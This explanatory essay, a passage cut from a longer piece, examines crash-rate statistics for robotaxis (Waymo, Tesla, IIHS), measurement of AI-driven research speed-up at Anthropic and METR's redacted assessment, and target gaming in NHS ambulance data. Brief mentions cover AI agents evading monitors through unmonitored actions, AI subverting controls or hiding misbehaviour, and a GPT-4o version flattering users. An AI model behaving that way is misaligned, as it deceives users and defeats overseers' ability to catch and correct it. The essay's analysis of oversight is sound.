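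That is a reasonable change for an agency looking for defects, but it makes trends harder to follow. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, and 30 of them are minor bumps from other drivers hitting its stationary cars. Its reports would fall from 100 to 70 without any change in safety. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 would first have to remove those bumps from the 2024 figure.

The reports also contain mistakes. NHTSA found that some companies had classified driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and vice versa. The regulator checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. It has declined to require independent verification of each report, because verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh.

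### The dispute over Tesla's redactions

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company may claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three. It tells companies to mark only the words that need protection, and it can reject a claim.

For about a year, Tesla was the only driverless operator to withhold all its crash narratives in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla released all 17 in May 2026. Electrek concluded that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found some of them concerning. By withholding the narratives, Tesla had therefore kept readers from seeing a good deal of information in its favour.

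Tesla still withholds the narratives of almost all its driver-assistance crashes. Electrek puts the share at 99.9% and reports that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of theirs. Tesla also withholds the software version on virtually all its reports, so outsiders can't see whether crashes became more common after an update.

Tesla has argued in court that releasing crash data would harm it financially, Electrek reports. That may well be true, but accurate news about crashes would harm any company with a bad record, and customers have good reason to want it. A narrative could also contain technical details that would help a rival, but that would justify removing a sentence, hardly every narrative in thousands of reports. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that redactions in the public reports seemed to go beyond confidential business information,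 according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words*.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies with driverless cars in commercial service to give the state the full text of their federal crash reports. State officials can therefore read narratives that the public can't. The requirement would remain even if NHTSA repealed its order.

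### Turning crashes into a rate

A crash count means little without mileage, which NHTSA doesn't routinely collect. The agency says its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It plans to replace the order with a permanent rule, which would be a good opportunity to require routine mileage reporting.

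Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its mileage voluntarily. It also lists the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can look up the reports. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that average human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023:

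Waymo's rate = 182 / 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles

Reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%.

Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.78, still far below the human rate. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its cars, even if another driver caused it.

Nobody can do this calculation for a company that keeps its mileage secret. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted ten crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, that a driver would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. Zoox's rate would be lower than Waymo's if it drove 10 million miles, but almost eight times as high if it drove one million.

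Even with mileage data, the raw reports need a lot of cleaning. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash took place. Of the 736 crashes that remained, it judged only 22% serious enough for a typical driver to report. Mileage also has to be split between trips with and without a safety driver. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes without a safety driver and 25 with one, and counting them all against only the driverless miles would have made its rate 39% too high.

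California now requires every company with driverless cars in commercial service to report its mileage each quarter. If the state publishes the figures, outsiders will be able to calculate each company's rates in California.

Tesla's safety reports have traditionally compared miles per crash with driver assistance on to an average for US drivers. Drivers use these systems heavily on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A person also supervises throughout, so the figure can't show how safe the software would be without that person.

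Miles per crash is also a misleading unit. Suppose one system goes from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million, and another goes from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has cut its crash rate by 25% and the second has halved it. Crashes per mile would show the difference.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are rare, so it takes a very long distance to measure them. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile and drives n miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

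P(no deaths) = e^(−rn).

The highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so

upper 95% bound on the death rate = 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They compared them with a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive

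n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) = about 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that distance. But the 3/n rule works only if nobody has died. One death would raise the bound to 4.7/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a large improvement would be hard to tell from luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a comparison based on deaths alone. The national average is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes freeways and country roads.

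Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so Waymo could show a reduction in injury crashes long before it could show one in deaths. Crashes that cause a serious injury or death fall between the two in frequency. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these than human drivers, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. A few more crashes may be added later, because Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

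Officials can't learn much about a driverless car's safety from the number of crashes in early testing. California requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a robotaxi company can apply to carry the public commercially. At Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate, average drivers would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time, and drivers with three times that rate would do so about 57% of the time. The state also asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe enough, and officials have to rely mainly on that.

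Changes to the software cause a similar problem later. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions, and a good average doesn't prove that the newest one is safe. In its first 10 million miles, a version as safe as the average would have about seven injury crashes, but it could easily have three or eleven by chance. Waymo therefore has to rely on pre-release tests to catch a bad update, as OpenAI should have done with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

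### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's 82% reduction depends on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%.

The choice of roads affects the comparison more. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo compared its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers, its reported reduction in injury crashes in Phoenix would rise from 71% to 92%. Waymo instead uses local crash records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting probably raises the human rate, because dense areas have more crashes, but it is the right comparison.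 Waymo publishes the data needed to check it. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

The unit has to match as well. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars that crash, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make the robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they should.

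An average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right standard for asking what happens if robotaxis replace typical traffic. A city deciding between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers would need a different one, but Waymo says that no public data on taxi crashes and mileage would support it. Waymo's insurance research, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, does compare its cars with newer human-driven vehicles, which tend to have better safety features:

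| Measure | Comparison | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | Waymo's estimate for local drivers | 82% |
| Injury crashes | The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Injury crashes | IIHS's estimate for local drivers | 81% |
| Injury insurance claims | All vehicles | 92% |
| Injury insurance claims | Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 90% |

IIHS provides the best outside check. Its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and their result for injuries is very close to Waymo's. They found a smaller reduction, 68%, for all crashes that a typical driver would report. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The reduction may be smaller partly because Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, so a light impact can do enough damage to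 count.

IIHS repeated the analysis but could not check the raw data independently. It relied on crash reports that companies had filed and mileage that Waymo had supplied. Still, only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its distance by 10%, the 82% reduction would become 80%. Its true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of what it reports for its injury rate to match the human rate.

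There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on city streets. This evidence doesn't extend to driverless cars in general, because no other company in the IIHS study published the mileage needed to test whether the same is true of its cars.

### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for five minutes without touching it has not crashed, even if someone dies because the firefighters arrived late. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies. California's new quarterly reports on immobilised cars should cover some of these cases. But the state's definition depends on whether a person has to intervene, so a car that blocks the way for three minutes and then drives off by itself may not count.

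California also requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, pointed out that the draft rules included no regular data on whether companies meet the 30-second limit. It asked for monthly figures on how many calls connect within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or longer. These figures are better than an average, which can hide long waits. If a company answered 990 calls in ten seconds and left ten crews waiting ten minutes each, its average would be 16 seconds, well within the limit.

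Police officers can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous. The number of notices will depend partly on how many officers are watching, so the notices will be more useful for finding problems than for ranking companies.

Crash rates per mile also don't show how robotaxis affect the total amount of driving. At Waymo's crash rate, a robotaxi trip probably makes the streets safer if it replaces a typical car journey, but it may not if it replaces a bus ride.

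Waymo also excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers, because it has driven too few miles on them. Its 82% figure is therefore weak evidence of how safely its cars drive at freeway speeds. But under California DMV's deployment rules, officials who find an imminent hazard can immediately restrict a company's fleet size, operating hours or types of road, without waiting for enough miles to calculate a rate. Such a hazard could include dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash.

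## Measuring AI development inside frontier laboratories

Nobody keeps independent records of how fast a frontier developer's unreleased models are improving, or of how much of the company's research those models do. By contrast, driverless cars crash on public roads, where police and insurers keep their own records. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on AI developers' internal progress as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Public benchmarks help little because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they show what a model can do but can't show how much it speeds up AI development.

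The speed of AI development matters because models that help build their successors could make each generation arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to find and fix problems. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In 2026 Anthropic published some of its internal figures on this and let METR, an outside evaluator, examine many more.

### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power, or compute. It also gave a snapshot of each at Anthropic.

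For the first measurement, Claude rated a sample of research and development tasks by how large a part AI played in them. The main result, as the journalist Ian Carlos Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. The share was under 1% at first.

Claude was rating itself and may have overstated how much work AI led, but the same bias would have raised the earlier figure too. If Claude wrongly gave itself the credit for 5% of the tasks that people led, the first figure would have been around 5% even if AI had led nothing. The rise is therefore stronger evidence than the 26%, provided that Claude rated both periods in the same way. It could still have made more mistakes in the later period, because as staff hand over more of the typing, the records contain more of Claude's output, even on tasks where a person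 made every important choice. Anthropic could check for this by having people who did the work rate a few hundred of the same tasks.

The 26% also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI leads 26 that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 that would each take ten hours. AI then leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 3.4% of the hours (26 / 766).

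The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest one task at a time at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because some work has to wait for a training run to finish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. That could happen, but the extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than those AI has already taken over.

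Anthropic's second measurement concerns its ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene. The share of actions monitored can overstate the protection that monitoring provides. If software monitors 99% of agents' actions and flags 60% of the harmful ones among them, it would catch about 59% of harmful actions overall, and fewer if an agent trying to avoid detection could find the unmonitored 1%. A company can estimate how often its monitors flag harmful actions by planting some and counting how many are flagged.

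The third measurement, on compute, needs a clear denominator and a long enough period. If a company uses 40% of its compute for research and a fifth of that for safety research, it could truthfully give the safety share as 20% of research compute or 8% of all compute. Anthropic's snapshot covers one week, which is too short to show a policy or a trend. If one large training run takes 60% of a company's compute for ten weeks of the year, the yearly average is 11.5%, but any single week will show either 60% or nothing. A quarterly average, with the figure for each week beside it, would be much more useful.

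Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures independently.

### Other metrics a company could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, and suggest who should collect them. Most of them appear here:

| Metric | Effort for the company | Who else could help |
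|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Low | |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | High | |
| Staff surveys about productivity | Low | Outside groups could design the survey |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Low | Governments could collect it in confidence |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Outside groups could build the time-tracking software |
| Reviews of past work to see which errors oversight missed | High | |
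| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Moderate | Governments could collect them in confidence |
| Number of researchers | Low | Outsiders can estimate it from public sources |
| How the company divides its compute | Low | Outsiders can estimate it; governments could collect it in confidence |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, instead of people | Low | Governments could collect it in confidence |
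| List of what AI systems have permission to do | Low | |

Anthropic's three measurements cover some of this, but an automation index doesn't show which research is speeding up. If AI doubled the pace of research on making models more capable but sped up safety research by only a fifth, the index could rise as much as if both had doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to compare progress in the two kinds of research. They suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide misbehaviour.

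The paper also distinguishes the oversight a company needs from the oversight it achieves. Automation can increase both. Agents keep detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which makes their work easier to check than a person's. But they also produce far more work, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A company could therefore accurately report more hours of review every quarter even as its oversight fell further short of what it needs.

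No metric on the list is reliable by itself. A falling number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. If the share of spending that goes to computers and the time staff spend supervising agents both rise in the same period, automation is the more likely explanation. Reviews of past work are the most laborious oversight metric, and probably the most valuable, because they count the errors that oversight missed.

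### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, like the training loss that engineers watch during a run, but on text the model hasn't seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10 = 2.30. At one in nine, the loss would be 2.20.

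Loss has some advantages over a benchmark. It improves smoothly, so a test of it doesn't suddenly become useless when models score near 100%, and engineers measure it anyway. It also follows fairly regular patterns called scaling laws, a simple version of which is

loss = E + A / C^α,

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from past training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss above E, and a hundred times the compute removes only 21%. With steady growth in compute and no better methods, then, loss should fall more and more slowly.

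In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A slowdown had been expected, so the acceleration suggests that methods improved, compute grew much faster, or both. Before relying on this result, an outsider would want to know whether OpenAI tested every model on the same code. AI-written code may be easier for another AI to predict, so if its share of the test set grew, loss could fall faster than ability rises.

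Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 on each, for a total of 500. Another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 2.4 on each, for a total of 480. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicts the whole passage better. For their results to be comparable, companies would need to report loss per character on the same text.

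Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a limit needs a metric, and Kaplan considers loss as a candidate in his essay on pacing the frontier. Loss has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Developers can also forecast loss from small training runs before starting a large one, but they can't reliably do this for most dangerous abilities.

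Developers normally want a low loss, but a legal limit on how fast it may fall would give them a reason to keep it high. They could do this by leaving out training text that resembles the test. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Loss is therefore more useful as a warning that progress has sped up than as a legal limit on its pace.

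### What METR could examine at Anthropic

METR used far more than a published curve to assess AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

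Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, forecasts of a future model's metrics, and interviews with staff. There were about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw staffing data and employee surveys.

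METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Fifteen people are too few to estimate an average, but they can explain what the numbers mean. One of them, Brinsa reports, said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, but with AI they were testing many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. An evaluator with only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to seriously consider hiring as an alternative explanation.

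METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released could go on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain, because progress continued at a faster rate after Mythos Preview instead of returning to the old one.

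### The estimate of about double

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to those after, and divided the second slope by the first. The result depends on how it did this:

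| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range in the second row comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

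*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier article about Mythos Preview, shows how much the choice of starting date can matter in analyzing Anthropic's figures. If the change begins with the model Opus 4.5, the growth of Anthropic's index speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, the ratio is 4.28. The larger ratio comes from a gain of about eight points in two months and would have been a poor basis for any forecast. METR's analysis included later models and so covered a longer period.

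The ratio also depends on the slope before the change. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. In the Opus 4.5 example, the ratio would be 1.6 if the normal earlier rate were 18 points a year instead of 15.5.

A slow start may also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the gain was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', so that the index understates their abilities. The second would explain a change in pace only if the difference in tuning has changed over time. Epoch AI, the research group that created the public index, found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since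 September 2024. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its points are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

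All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. AI may have sped up Anthropic's progress on such tasks much more than on open-ended work, such as deciding which question to study.

### Why staff can feel 12 times faster

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The result could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, because progress also depends on things other than researchers' work.

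In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For total growth to double from two to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Because the speed-up and its causes are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

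Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × compute for experiments).

If compute for experiments doesn't speed up, researchers must do four times as much work to double the rate of discovery and nine times as much to triple it. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten, close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

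The agreement is encouraging, but other people convert the same kind of survey into estimates of overall progress very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier claim by Anthropic that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which is about 40-fold if we start from the fourfold gain in the title. Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, guesses that about fivefold would be enough. A reported 12-fold gain is therefore either well short of what a doubling requires or more than twice as large as necessary, depending on which conversion is right.

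The surveys also have weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey results were little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed the results poorly. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people, one such mistake changes the result by five percentage points.

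METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR published its review of the report it first received alongside an updated review, so readers can see which faults Anthropic planned to correct.

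### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

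METR also saw the private version of the report, which was less definite and gave a central estimate of just under two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

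METR was right about this. The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would have pictured a figure well below the threshold. If an estimate of 1.97 were about as uncertain as METR's later one, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be around 46%. Anthropic had reason to put that chance lower because it suspected the estimate was too high. It could have added a sentence giving the estimate, that suspicion and the possibility that the threshold had been crossed, without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

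METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

By early November, Anthropic had warned in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

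How METR's figure of 1.9 compares with the doubling threshold depends on the baseline and on whether AI alone has to account for the doubling. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than the average, METR's 1.9 becomes 1.6. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the factor from AI alone is 1.72. Anthropic could settle the first question by publishing the baseline in points per year, and the second by publishing the formula it uses.

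### What Anthropic withheld

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Publishing it might therefore have produced more disagreement instead of confirming the estimate. That is a good reason to want it published, since other researchers might have interpreted it differently. Readers currently have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (the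 assessment, quoted by Brinsa).

Withheld evidence can also be unfavorable to the company. In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report, on whether its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version couldn't have known this without METR's warning.

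### The UK committee's request

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to hand over the complete assessment, or explain each redaction, by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

White replied on the last day that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full assessment or the omitted information. White gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

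Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter. He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

His distinction is sound. The risk that rivals will copy a method justifies limiting how many people read about it, and METR's staff, who are not rivals, had already read about it. However, a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than an evaluator whose future work depends on discretion, and its members may not be able to interpret training metrics. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the text in a secure room, without keeping a copy. The committee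 would then be responsible for telling the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress go further and subpoena the full assessment, along with whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject. Unlike a letter, a subpoena would not let the company choose who reads its evidence.

### What an outside check needs

An evaluator needs the records from which the company calculated its figures. METR needed the numbers behind the public sentence to calculate the 1.97, and it needed the scores of unreleased models to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. For Anthropic's automation index, an evaluator would need the sampled tasks and Claude's rating of each one. It could then draw its own sample and have people rate it. An evaluator should also run some of the tests on unreleased models itself, which METR did not do, because otherwise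 any mistake in the company's scores will carry over into the evaluator's estimate.

The evaluator also needs to interview staff, and to choose the interviewees itself. If managers choose them, they may leave out people like the researcher who credited hiring. Some questions, such as whether people feel under pressure to approve AI's work quickly, are best asked in an anonymous survey that the evaluator runs.

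The evaluator must also control its conclusions and be able to publish them even if the company objects. A company's ability to withdraw can weaken this independence. In an earlier METR exercise with several companies, any of them could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to ask for awkward records. Companies could remove the problem by agreeing at the start that any withdrawal will be announced, with its date and the evaluator's account of what it had asked for.

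Readers then need to know what the company removed. In that earlier report, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The November assessment is better because it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also states that it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

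METR could also report which way the redacted evidence moved its estimate, and by how much. Readers know that the public benchmarks gave 1.9 and that METR settled on about two, but they can't tell whether the redacted evidence raised the estimate, lowered it or only made METR more confident. A sentence such as "without the redacted evidence, our estimate would have been 1.6" would answer that without revealing to rivals anything about how to train a model.

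## What publication does to measurement

When the law requires an operator to publish a figure, the operator may improve the service, improve only the figure, or stop measuring whatever might embarrass it.

### English health targets

From 2001, the government published a yearly star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England. Trusts are the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. Managers whose trust got a bad rating faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

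A 1996 target required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services reached only about 40% in that time. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

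Corrections of this kind show up in a chart of response times. Normally, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as the times get longer. In the altered records, it jumped at eight minutes and dropped straight afterwards. An auditor can measure the jump by using times further from the target to estimate how many responses to expect in each band. Here is an invented example for a service with 1,000 emergencies:

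| Response time (minutes) | Expected responses | Recorded responses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 7½ | 90 | 92 |
| 7½ to 8 | 80 | 128 |
| 8 to 8½ | 70 | 31 |
| 8½ to 9 | 60 | 50 |
| 9 to 9½ | 50 | 49 |

The service recorded 48 more responses than expected just before the target and 49 fewer in the minute after it. A count of 80 typically varies by about 9 (its square root) by chance, so chance can't explain a gap of 48. If 710 ambulances really arrived in time, the extra 48 raise the result from 71% to 75.8%, which is enough for the service to pass.

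Crews may drive faster when they are about to miss the target, so a jump doesn't prove that anyone altered the records. An auditor can check by comparing the recorded times with data that managers can't edit, such as the vehicles' satellite tracking.

Other kinds of gaming leave no jump in the chart. Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. Hospitals had a four-hour target for emergency patients, and sometimes kept people waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting it. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true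 number is probably higher.

### Did the service improve as well?

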